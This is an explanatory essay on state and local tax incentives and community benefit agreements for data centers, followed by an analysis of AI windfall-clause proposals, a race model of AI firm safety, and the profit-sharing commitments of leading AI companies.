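Several states paused new tax exemptions for data centers in 2026. Ohio legislators had voted in 2025 to end the exemption for future data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. On May 27, 2026, he told the state's tax credit board to stop considering new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry's growth. On June 5, after the Illinois legislature had failed to act, Governor JB Pritzker ordered a pause on new agreements starting July 1, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax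 Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Arizona put a three-year moratorium on new exemptions into its budget.

Massachusetts stopped taking applications, and Nebraska's governor ended data centers' access to the state's main incentive program in July, according to Leddy's *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (2026). New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centers and promised to seek repeal of their sales-tax exemption. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025, though it still taxes the electricity that data centers use.

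The pauses mostly apply to new agreements, so they won't save much for years, because companies that already have certificates can keep buying servers tax-free. Washington State addressed this by ending its exemption for replacement servers on July 1, according to Venable's summary of the law. In the earlier example, the state would still exempt the first $600 million but would collect the second. Walczak objects that companies invested on the understanding that the exemption would last until at least 2048. The objection is fair, and it is also a reason for legislators not to promise an uncapped exemption for decades.

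Virginia had the biggest fight. The state Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, and expected that to raise more than $1.9 billion over two years. The House wanted to keep it until 2035 and attach clean energy standards. The regular session ended without a budget, and the two chambers settled days before the fiscal year ended on June 30. They kept the exemption without the clean energy standards and created a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use.

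A data center drawing 1,000 megawatts around the clock would pay about $96 million a year. The state will return anything it collects above $600 million a year, which is less than a third of what companies reported saving in fiscal 2025. The tax lasts only for the two-year budget, and the exemption's cost can keep growing in the meantime.

A legislative committee is due to recommend changes before the 2027 session. If it proposes ending the exemption early, the state will have to decide what to do about Amazon, which qualified for an extension beyond 2035 by promising to invest at least $35 billion. JLARC warned in 2024 that withdrawing the extension could bring a legal challenge, because Amazon had negotiated its expansion in Virginia assuming it would receive the extension.

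## What host communities receive

The county or city that hosts a data center has gains and losses separate from the state's. It gains construction and permanent jobs, property tax (after any abatement) and whatever payments its officials negotiated. It gives up water, quiet, clean air and land, and it has to provide services such as fire protection. The results have been very different in Loudoun County in Virginia, Richland Parish in Louisiana and the city of Lancaster in Pennsylvania.

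### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun has about 200 data centers. In fiscal 2027 the county expects them to pay $417 million in tax on their buildings and $879 million on the equipment inside, according to City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank. The total of about $1.3 billion is 45 percent of the county's tax revenue, or roughly $2,900 for each of its 440,000 residents. The county estimates that it spends 4 cents on services for data centers for every dollar they pay in tax, compared with 25 cents for ordinary commercial property. After paying for those services, it would have about $2,800 per resident left.

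Homeowners in Loudoun pay 80.5 cents in tax per $100 of assessed value, around 30 percent less than in neighboring Fairfax and Alexandria. Rising house values still added about $141 to the average tax bill this year, Blue Ridge Leader reported. The county has also spent data center revenue on schools, roads and parks, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) put the county's reserves at about $1.4 billion.

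The main local complaints are about noise, appearance and closeness to homes. Cooling equipment makes a constant low hum, and operators run diesel generators for a few hours a month. Data centers cover only about 3 percent of Loudoun County, but they cluster around Ashburn, where some are across the street from dense neighborhoods. The UCLA Institute of the Environment and Sustainability's *Introducing POWERLESS* adds higher energy and water rates, secrecy and health effects to these complaints.

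A retired teacher quoted in Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers. If every household in the county paid $1,500 more, the county would raise about $220 million, a sixth of what data centers pay now. That could make up for a gradual decline in revenue for some years, but it couldn't replace everything the industry pays.

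Revenue could fall because servers lose their taxable value quickly. Suppose a county assesses servers at 50 percent of their price in the first year and 10 points less each year after that, and taxes them at Loudoun's rate of $4.15 per $100. A company with $10 billion of servers pays about $208 million in the first year and $42 million in the fifth. If it then spends another $10 billion to replace them, the tax returns to $208 million. Marketplace reports that older data centers pay less, so Loudoun has had to keep approving new ones, while City Journal expects revenue from existing sites to keep rising as owners upgrade. The outcome depends on how much owners spend on replacements.

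Loudoun County pays into a stabilization fund in case revenue falls. The *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) from the Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, attributes 69 percent of this year's growth in tax revenue to data centers. It urges the county to slow its spending and use the surplus to reduce debt.

Loudoun also gains partly at the expense of other Virginians, who help pay for the state's sales-tax exemption but get none of the county's property tax. Opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property tax brings in (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Their claim is true only if most of the data centers would have come without the exemptions.

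### Richland Parish, Louisiana

Richland Parish has about 20,000 residents. Its average weekly wage was $870 in late 2025, or roughly $45,000 a year, according to TechRadar. Meta's Hyperion campus is supposed to employ 500 people there permanently, and the parish has agreed to cut the company's property tax if it hires them.

For the project's second phase, Meta can get a 60 percent property tax cut by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs that pay about $93,000, and an 80 percent cut once it reaches 500 jobs, according to the radio station KPEL. The last 200 jobs could cost the parish more in tax revenue each year than the new employees would earn. Suppose the second phase would normally owe $100 million a year in property tax, which is probably a low guess for a project with a total budget above $50 billion. Meta would pay $40 million with 300 jobs and $20 million with 500. The parish would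 lose $20 million a year for 200 more jobs, or $100,000 per job.

TechRadar puts Meta's tax breaks at more than $3 billion, or over $6 million per permanent job. Much of this is probably waived sales tax on servers, so the parish bears only part of the cost. The cost is also smaller if Meta would have built elsewhere without the tax breaks. If only a third of the $3 billion were a real loss, the loss would still be $2 million per job.

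Still, the project is bringing a lot of money into a poor place. Meta pays tens of millions of dollars a year in taxes that support local services, according to Louisiana Economic Development. That is at least $1,000 per resident. Sales tax from construction has paid for record supplements to teachers' salaries, but the parish agreed to cut the property tax that should replace this revenue when construction ends.

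Meta has also made gifts and pledges. Graduates of the parish's high schools can get full scholarships for data center trade courses, and Meta has helped pay for equipment for the sheriff and a fire district (Meta 2026). Meta's *One Year In* (2025) claims $875 million in contracts with Louisiana businesses, though those businesses could be anywhere in the state. Moneywise reports that Meta pledged $200 million for local infrastructure, or $10,000 per parish resident, but much of it may go to roads and water systems that the campus needs.

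Construction has disrupted the parish, Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*. TechRadar reported that house prices rose by more than 170 percent within months of the announcement. Few houses sell in a place this small, so a handful of expensive sales could produce that number, and the true rise is probably much smaller. Any large rise helps sellers and hurts renters.

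### Lancaster, Pennsylvania

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a locality money, jobs or limits on nuisance. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) describes Lancaster's as the first known agreement specific to data centers. The 20-year agreement covers three buildings on two campuses, where the developer expects about 300 jobs.

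The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), in the version city officials put to the council, divides $20 million equally between an economic development fund and a clean energy fund. For each of the first two buildings, the developer pays $2.5 million into each fund when the building obtains construction financing, and the same again within 30 days of its opening. The developer owes nothing to either fund for the third building, which at about a million square feet is nearly as large as the other two together. Columbia Law School gives the total as $20.25 million, but the contract counts the extra $250,000 toward the $20 million. The $20 million is a one-time contribution equal to roughly $345 for each of the city's approximately 58,000 residents. The developer gets no tax breaks from the city, so this money comes on top of ordinary city taxes.

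| Promise | Term | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20m in eight installments | Nothing due until construction starts, apart from $250,000 for planning |
| Noise | No louder at nearby homes than the quietest hour before construction | After a complaint, the city can demand a new test only once every two years |
| Water | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | The contract has no routine reporting of water use |
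| Clean electricity | 100 percent | Renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the US count, and a 10-year contract satisfies the 20-year requirement |
| Local jobs | "Good faith efforts" to hire residents | No required number |

Columbia Law School criticizes the noise clause for not setting a decibel limit, but the contract does specify how to measure one, so each location will have a number once engineers have taken the readings. Its stronger criticism is that the limit applies to each campus separately, so the two together could exceed it. The water cap is strict, since the site's previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*.

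The money is well protected. The owners must provide security before construction financing closes on the first building, either a $20 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if they don't) or a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. If they miss a payment and don't make it within ten business days, the city can draw on the security. They have 30 days to fix other breaches, or 60 if they have started and need longer. After that, the city can ask a court to order compliance and, in the worst case, to stop operations.

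Residents can't enforce the agreement. Under Section 13.3, it is not for "enforcement by any third party," so a neighbor kept awake by generators depends on the city to sue. The owners' obligations also begin only when they hold all their permits with no appeals pending. The Keystone (2025) reported that a resident was appealing the project's approval while construction went ahead. Read literally, the contract could let his appeal delay payments to the city.

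| | Loudoun County | Richland Parish | Lancaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | About 10,000, at 50 per data center | 500 promised | About 300 expected |
| Construction work | Nearly continuous | Several years | Three buildings in phases |
| Property tax | Full rate | Cut by up to 80% in the second phase | No city abatement |
| Tax from data centers, per resident | $2,900 a year | At least $1,000 a year | Not published |
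| Negotiated payments, per resident | Small | $10,000 once, if Meta keeps its pledge | $345 once |
| Tax breaks per permanent job | None from the county | Over $6m, state and local | None from the city |

### Other agreements

Loudoun never needed a large negotiated payment because it collects the full tax. Most localities that have negotiated payments gave up tax to get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements, most of them obtained through public records requests. Its rule of thumb is that a community payment should at least equal the tax the locality gives up.

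By that rule, Cedar Rapids, Iowa, did badly. The city will rebate an estimated $529 million of property tax over 20 years and receive $18 million for a community fund, about 3 cents for each dollar it returns. It still expects to keep around $470 million in tax, so it gains overall if the project would not have come without the rebate. El Paso, Texas, offers an 80 percent rebate worth about $110 million in the first phase and requires 50 jobs, or $2.2 million per required job.

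The St. Louis agreement has better terms. The developer will seek no abatement and will pay $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in total. It must also pay set damages if it hires fewer people than agreed or if tax revenue falls short of the forecast. The federation concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements, but this contradicts its own descriptions, in which missing the job target also costs the developer money in El Paso and in Warrenton, Missouri.

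The federation also points out that Warrenton, a city of 8,429 people, will issue $85 billion in bonds for its project, or about $10 million per resident. Missouri uses these bonds to set up a payment in lieu of taxes, and the company usually buys them itself, so residents don't owe the money. Warrenton does give up most of the equipment tax for at least 15 years, because the developer will pay most local bodies only a quarter of the usual amount.

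### Counting the jobs

Loudoun and Lancaster each get about one permanent job for every 5,000 to 7,000 square feet of data center. Construction employs far more people for a shorter time. The St. Louis developer projects 1,050 construction jobs and about 200 permanent ones.

Company-commissioned studies often give much higher job estimates. FGV Projetos, a Brazilian consultancy, estimated that a 100-megawatt (MW) AI data center would create about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones, according to *Data Centers* (2026). Two companies, one of them a data center developer, paid for the study. Meta's figure of 500 jobs at the 5,000 MW Hyperion site comes to 10 per 100 MW, but it is not directly comparable with FGV's because it covers only people who work at the site.

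FGV Projetos used an input–output model, the standard method for such studies. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these models add up three groups of workers: those who build or run the data center (direct jobs), those who work for its suppliers (indirect), and those whose employers benefit when the first two groups spend their wages (induced). The modeler multiplies spending by the share that stays in the area, then by a jobs-per-dollar figure.

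The result therefore depends heavily on the local share. Suppose a project spends $300 million on construction, and each $1 million of local spending supports six jobs for a year. The model gives 720 jobs if 40 percent of the money stays in the county and 1,440 if 80 percent does. The models also estimate gross effects, so when an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the data center job counts as new even if the hospital can't find a replacement.

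A more convincing study would compare counties that won a data center with similar counties that nearly did, and track jobs and incomes in both for several years. Yue and Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties with and without new data centers, but they studied electricity prices. Published figures on local jobs and incomes come mostly from models. The federation still lists as open questions what share of a project's jobs are permanent and whether any host has a documented case of a new local industry growing up around a data center, as opposed to more money in the budget.

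Loudoun is the host community most likely to have gained from data centers. Developers have built them there for so long that construction provides steady careers, which an organizer for the electricians' union described to City Journal as "six-figure blue-collar jobs." Landowners have done even better. In November 2025 a businessman sold 97 acres for $615 million, more than ten times what the land had sold for four years earlier. A rural parish with a single campus can't expect the same, because its construction work will end.

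### Why some places get more

The most important difference between Loudoun and Richland Parish is how easily the developer could go elsewhere. Loudoun had fiber-optic cables, available power and a cluster of existing data centers, and its economic development chief, Buddy Rizer, says nobody could get a project to market faster. The county could therefore charge full property tax. Richland Parish had land and a utility willing to build, but many other rural places could offer the same.

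Secrecy weakens localities further because officials can't find out what others were paid, and a small city may be negotiating its first deal with a company that has already negotiated a dozen. The agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, treats building plans as confidential and lets the developer review and redact documents before the city releases them. Only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidies disclose which companies receive them, according to the same federation's *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*.

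The timing of negotiations also matters. Lancaster's zoning officer told the developers in February 2025 that existing rules already allowed data centers. They bought the land and began work, and the city negotiated only afterward, when it could no longer easily refuse. The one thing it could offer was an exemption from the stricter data center zoning it was writing, which the agreement grants. Residents had little say, and the group Lancaster Stands Up reported that it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted.

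Frederick County, Maryland, shows that a locality can still negotiate a good deal after approving a project. In September 2026 the developer Catellus agreed to fund more than $110 million in community investments (under $400 per resident), cut its planned building by nearly 20 percent and eventually use 80 percent less drinking water, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). In return, the county will freeze its zoning rules while Catellus builds. Catellus had good reason to pay for that certainty, because residents had tried to overturn the county's data center zoning in a referendum before the state's highest court blocked it.

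Finally, developers' informal donations aren't always legally enforceable, a Columbia University lawyer told Spotlight PA (2026). Anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept money explicitly in exchange for approval, but it can make binding agreements for benefits connected to the harm a project may cause, such as better emergency services. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, gives dollar figures for community spending but leaves the spending to the developer's sole discretion. Even binding terms are mostly untested, and several people the federation interviewed did not know of any data center that had closed.

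### Leverage after construction

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign companies that invested in mines and oil fields. Before it invests, a company can choose among countries and obtain generous terms. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can demand more. If this holds for data centers, localities should be able to raise taxes after the buildings are up.

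Two Virginia cases fit the theory. Prince William County, next to Loudoun, collected $293.7 million from data centers in 2024, up 77 percent in a year (Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report*, 2025). It then raised its tax on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100, which it expected to bring in another $18 million a year (InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers*, 2025). It also took vehicles out of that tax class so that the increase would fall only on data centers (WTOP's *Prince William County's data center tax revenue jumps nearly 70%*). The state followed in 2026 with its tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which applies to data centers already built.

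A data center's owner, unlike a mine's, can move much of the tax base. It can't move the building, the substation or the grid connection, but it replaces the servers every few years and could put the next generation in another state or leave the building half empty. Equipment brings in about two-thirds of what Loudoun collects from data centers.

The threat to leave is weak at the moment. On $10 billion of servers, Prince William's increase would cost about $68 million over five years under the assessment schedule used earlier, less than 1 percent of the purchase price. A company that moved would have to find another site with enough power, which can take years. More than a year after the increase, a developer was still asking Prince William to approve nearly 2,000 acres of data centers. The threat would be stronger if power became easy to find.

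Developers can also stop the bargain from changing by fixing taxes and rules in advance. Festus, Missouri, has agreed to a 25-year schedule of equipment tax cuts. In DeKalb, ordinances that the city passes later apply to the project only if the developer wants them to. Frederick County will be in breach if it restricts the project through zoning or legislation. A locality that signs such terms gives up most of the leverage that Vernon described. The federation recommends that governments grant tax breaks only with a chance to renegotiate after five years, which is about the life of a generation of servers.

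A developer has a harder time protecting itself from state tax increases, because a county can't promise what the legislature will do. But when a state raises taxes on data centers, the host communities may not receive the money. Virginia will spend part of its new revenue on transit and schools in Arlington, Alexandria and Fairfax, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, although Loudoun and Prince William have most of the data centers.

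A host community can also become dependent on its data centers. Loudoun could demand quieter buildings or refuse new ones, but data centers provide almost half of the local taxes that fund its budget, so each refusal makes the next budget harder to balance.

### Refusals and moratoriums

Some localities have refused anyway. Loudoun used to approve data centers in certain zones without public hearings (Piedmont Environmental Council, *Data Centers in Loudoun*). It ended that practice in March 2025 but let projects already in the pipeline continue. In September 2026, its supervisors delayed a vote on a proposal to stop 23 of those projects (Fitzgerald 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). Prince William's supervisors unanimously rejected the 2,000-acre plan in July 2026 (WTOP 2026, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*). In 2025, a judge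 had blocked the county's Digital Gateway, planned as one of the largest data center campuses in the world (Washington Examiner, *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia*).

Opposition has spread quickly. The federation tracked 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 33 from 2026 and two from 2024. The group was looking for examples and its list is not exhaustive, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the total. Fourteen are moratoriums, which usually last from a few months to about a year while officials write rules on noise, water and location. Denver, Seattle, Minneapolis and New Orleans have one. Another 23 are zoning ordinances, many of which classify data centers as industrial or require a public hearing.

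Voters have gone further than councils. In June 2026, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, the first in the country to pass by ballot. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require public approval before the city can offer a data center developer any tax incentive. That requirement may strengthen residents' bargaining position more than a ban would, because a developer who wants an incentive has to persuade the people who will live next to the project.

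New York has the broadest restriction, a one-year halt on large data centers that Governor Kathy Hochul ordered on July 14, 2026, in Executive Order 62. It was the first statewide moratorium, and the only other one in the federation's review was proposed in a South Carolina bill. The pause gives localities time to write rules before they negotiate, though developers can spend that year building in states that still want them. If enough places stop accepting data centers, the remaining hosts will have fewer competitors and could ask for more, unless they have already fixed their terms for 20 years.

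## Windfall clauses

Lancaster began bargaining with its data center developer only after it had lost most of its leverage. Supporters of windfall clauses want to avoid that mistake by asking firms early to promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise costs a firm very little while such profits are unlikely, but a firm that already expects them has much less reason to sign.

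The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a "common good principle," under which people should develop superintelligent AI only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that a company could follow it by keeping its profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps $1 trillion a year, and sharing anything above that with everyone. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, presented the windfall clause as a way to put Bostrom's principle into practice. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the proposal most fully in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which includes a payment schedule and a legal defense. They wrote that they were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

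### What a firm would owe

A firm that signs promises to pay part of its yearly profits to a separate body, the distributor. The payment depends on the firm's pre-tax profits as a share of world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. This keeps the thresholds meaningful if AI makes the economy grow very fast. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the schedule with four brackets, which work like income tax brackets:

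- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output
- 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent on anything above 10 percent

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at $120 billion of profit, and the 20 percent rate would start at $1.2 trillion. A firm earning $500 billion would pay nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 percent of the other $380 billion, or $3.8 billion. That is less than 50 cents for each person in the world, compared with the roughly $2,900 per resident that Loudoun County collects from data centers every year.

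| Pre-tax profit | Share of world output | Payment | Payment as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120bn | 0.1% | nothing | 0% |
| $500bn | 0.4% | $3.8bn | 0.8% |
| $1.2tn | 1% | $10.8bn | 0.9% |
| $2tn | 1.7% | $171bn | 8.5% |
| $5tn | 4.2% | $771bn | 15.4% |

O'Keefe and colleagues set the 1 percent rate low so that firms would get used to paying while little was at stake, and so that a firm would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. They noted that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1 percent of its profits to charity.

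Saudi Aramco was the only company found to have profits above 0.1 percent of world output in 2018, when Apple's were about 0.06 percent. Technology companies have since passed that threshold, which is now about $120 billion. Apple's annual report for fiscal 2025 shows about $133 billion of pre-tax profit and Microsoft's about $124 billion, so they would owe roughly $130 million and $40 million under the clause. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly still below the threshold. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier this year, which would be very low for a company earning $120 billion a year.

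No company is close to the 20 percent bracket. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is designing a fund to receive windfall money, has estimated that the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of it. Based on its fiscal 2025 profits, Apple would be more than $1 trillion short.

### Which profits count

The illustrative schedule counts all of a firm's profits, including those of its subsidiaries, whether or not they come from AI, so Apple would owe its $130 million mostly for selling phones. Counting all profits makes the payment easy to check against published accounts and stops a firm from avoiding it by moving profits into a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that a firm would gain nothing by selling its AI business to a company outside the clause, because the sale price would count as profit.

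A large technology company might agree to share only its AI profits. Someone would then have to separate those from its other profits, much as regulators have to divide a power plant's cost among customers. Suppose a firm's AI products bring in $2 trillion a year, have $500 billion in costs of their own, and share $400 billion in data center costs with the firm's other services. If the firm assigns 90 percent of the shared cost to AI, its AI profit is $1.14 trillion and it owes $10.2 billion. If it assigns 40 percent, the profit is $1.34 trillion and it owes $38.8 billion. Both methods could be defensible, and the firm's own accountants would choose between them. Counting all the firm's profits is cruder but much harder to manipulate.

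Because the clause applies to pre-tax profit, a firm paying its top rate and taxed at more than 50 percent could owe more than a dollar on each extra dollar it earned. Calculating the payment on after-tax profit would fix this. O'Keefe and colleagues left the interaction with taxes for later work.

### Who receives the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three kinds of distributor. One is a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants where they expect the money to improve lives most. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, which could pay out cash or invest for future generations. The third would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty.

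To keep the fund honest, the proposal would require several managers to approve each grant and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to sue the managers for misusing the money. Lancaster's agreement gives outsiders no such right.

### Why directors may sign

A company's directors have a duty to act in its interest, so shareholders might sue to stop them from giving away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' judgment and accept that charity can help a company by earning goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate gifts, and the companies won them all.

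Delaware courts require a gift to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income, as a rough guide. A windfall payment could exceed that. The main legal argument for allowing it is that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, as they do with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought a pre-tax gain of over $5.3 billion. That was many times the company's value when it granted them, but the grant was reasonable at the time.

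O'Keefe and colleagues showed how small the expected cost could be by imagining a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it reached those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year and multiplied by the 1 percent chance, the expected cost is $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

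This argument gets weaker as AI improves. If a firm today saw a 10 percent chance of owing the same sum from 2040 onward, the same formula would give about $112 billion, which few directors could call a routine gift. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the argument to weaken and called the project time-sensitive. However, under the illustrative schedule, the payment would stay under 10 percent of profits until a firm earned about $2.3 trillion a year. A firm could also ask its shareholders to approve the clause, which would remove most of the legal doubt.

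### When firms would join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether firms would sign such a clause out of self-interest. They started from an older model of a race to build extremely powerful AI. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning is worth 1, and a disaster leaves every firm with 0. A number called enmity measures how much a firm minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

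Suppose two firms both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, here 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The rival could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Losing to a leader that is 40 percent safe is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the rival has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were more careful and chose a safety of 0.5, the rival would do better by cutting corners and winning.

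Under a windfall clause, the winner gives part of the prize to good causes. Bova and colleagues use a second number, "donation enmity," for how firms feel about those causes. At 0 a donated prize is as good as winning, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The clause makes losing less bad, so the rival has less reason to take risks and the leader can be safer. The table applies their formulas to the example, with a donation enmity of 0.4.

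| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 71 percent, because without the clause it has a 60 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Even a full pledge is better for it than no clause. Bova and colleagues also considered firms that sign before anyone knows who is ahead. In their base case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent, and both firms gain from pledging everything if donation enmity is 0.4 or less. In a more dangerous race, such as one with more firms, they would accept causes they like even less.

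The result depends on a large pledge. Under the illustrative schedule, a firm earning $2 trillion would pay 8.5 percent of its profit, and a pledge of that size would raise the leader's safety in the example from 0.40 to 0.42. So a pledge small enough for directors to sign would do very little to slow a race.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This addresses O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that investors might prefer firms that had not signed. But it gives each competitor a veto, and the competitors now include several Chinese companies. A leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway would lose by signing.

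The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement during the race, because they would lose the extra safety. After the race, the winner already has that benefit and would be better off keeping the money.

### Who would control the money

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), the pseudonymous writer Larks argues that the clause would mostly benefit the managers of the winning firm. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company can spend a tenth of its profits. If the clause takes half of all profits and management chooses the causes, the chief executive has 5 percent to spend freely and decides where another 50 percent goes. Larks argues that many very rich people care more about politics and pet projects than about personal luxuries, so this control could make winning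 more attractive. The losers would also get less, because their savings include shares in the winner, which would pay out less under the clause.

Larks's argument can be tested in Bova and colleagues' model, which assumes that winners and losers feel the same about the donations. If instead the winner values donations it controls as much as profits, and rivals dislike those donations as much as they dislike the winner's profits, a pledge of any size leaves every payoff, and therefore the risk of disaster, the same as without a clause. If rivals dislike the donations more than the profits, for instance because the winner would spend the money on politics, the race becomes more dangerous.

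Readers of Larks's essay replied that the distributors O'Keefe and colleagues described would be independent of the firm. Larks answered that, as far as Larks knew, no firm had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over such a trust if one did. Another reader suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce chief executives' incentive to race, but thought the clause would then have little effect on shareholders who already give to charity. Board oversight of the spending would not help much either, because boards at many technology companies are weak.

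Larks's preferred fix is for firms to name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones at every firm. Equal cash payments to everyone would qualify. This answers the objection well, and a firm could adopt it at no extra cost when it signs. The objection remains serious for promises that leave the recipients to be decided later, including most of those AI firms have made so far.

### What AI firms have promised

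In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that they exist to benefit humanity. None of the statements includes a sum of money. No leading AI firm is known to have signed a windfall clause, but two have made similar commitments.

OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall clause when it moved in 2019 from a pure nonprofit to a "capped-profit" structure. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If a first-round investor's $10 million stake had produced $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion.

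OpenAI no longer caps its investors' returns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, the OpenAI Foundation now resembles the European foundations that control companies such as Novo Nordisk, in that a charity may receive distributions from a competitive business. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would hold about 26 percent of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation has since initially committed $25 billion to health programs, disease research and AI resilience.

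The public both gained and lost from this change. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received nothing unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, whereas its shares have value now. And $25 billion is more than six years of payments from a $500 billion firm under the illustrative schedule. But the caps would have given the nonprofit all returns above a certain point. Now most of the gains from an extreme success will go to other shareholders, which is what a windfall clause is supposed to prevent.

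Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth about $50 billion. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips 2026) reports that the fund will be an entity within the company, and that Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving but said little else about whom the fund will support. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but found it too abstract to judge.

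At any profit that now seems likely, 5 percent of the shares would pay more than the illustrative windfall clause. If a company earned $500 billion and paid all of it out as dividends, the fund would receive $25 billion, ignoring taxes, compared with $3.8 billion under the clause. The clause would pay more only above about $1.5 trillion of profit. The weakness of Anthropic's plan is who controls the money. If the company's managers choose the recipients, Larks's objection applies directly.

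Google offers one encouraging precedent. When it filed to go public in 2004, it said it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits in some form, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. But that promise was small and came due almost immediately.

### How the clause compares with data center deals

Data center deals raise several of the same questions as windfall clauses, including whether a company's promise can be enforced. A windfall clause would be stronger than the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is unenforceable, because O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause as a contract that gives the distributor the right to sue. They also suggested making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees.

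Even so, Lancaster has better protection for its $20 million, because the developer must provide security for it. Nobody could guarantee a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars in the same way. If the company didn't pay, the distributor's only recourse would be to sue one of the most powerful companies in the world.

Terms have also changed after the parties agreed on them, as with OpenAI's caps and its contract with Microsoft. Some of that contract's terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it, were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. The software developer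 Willison (2026) took this as the end of the AGI clause.

Microsoft and OpenAI were free to rewrite their own contract. A windfall clause would therefore need a distributor independent enough to refuse a firm's request to change the terms. A data center's owner loses some leverage after construction, but an AI firm would be far more powerful when the payments came due than when it signed.

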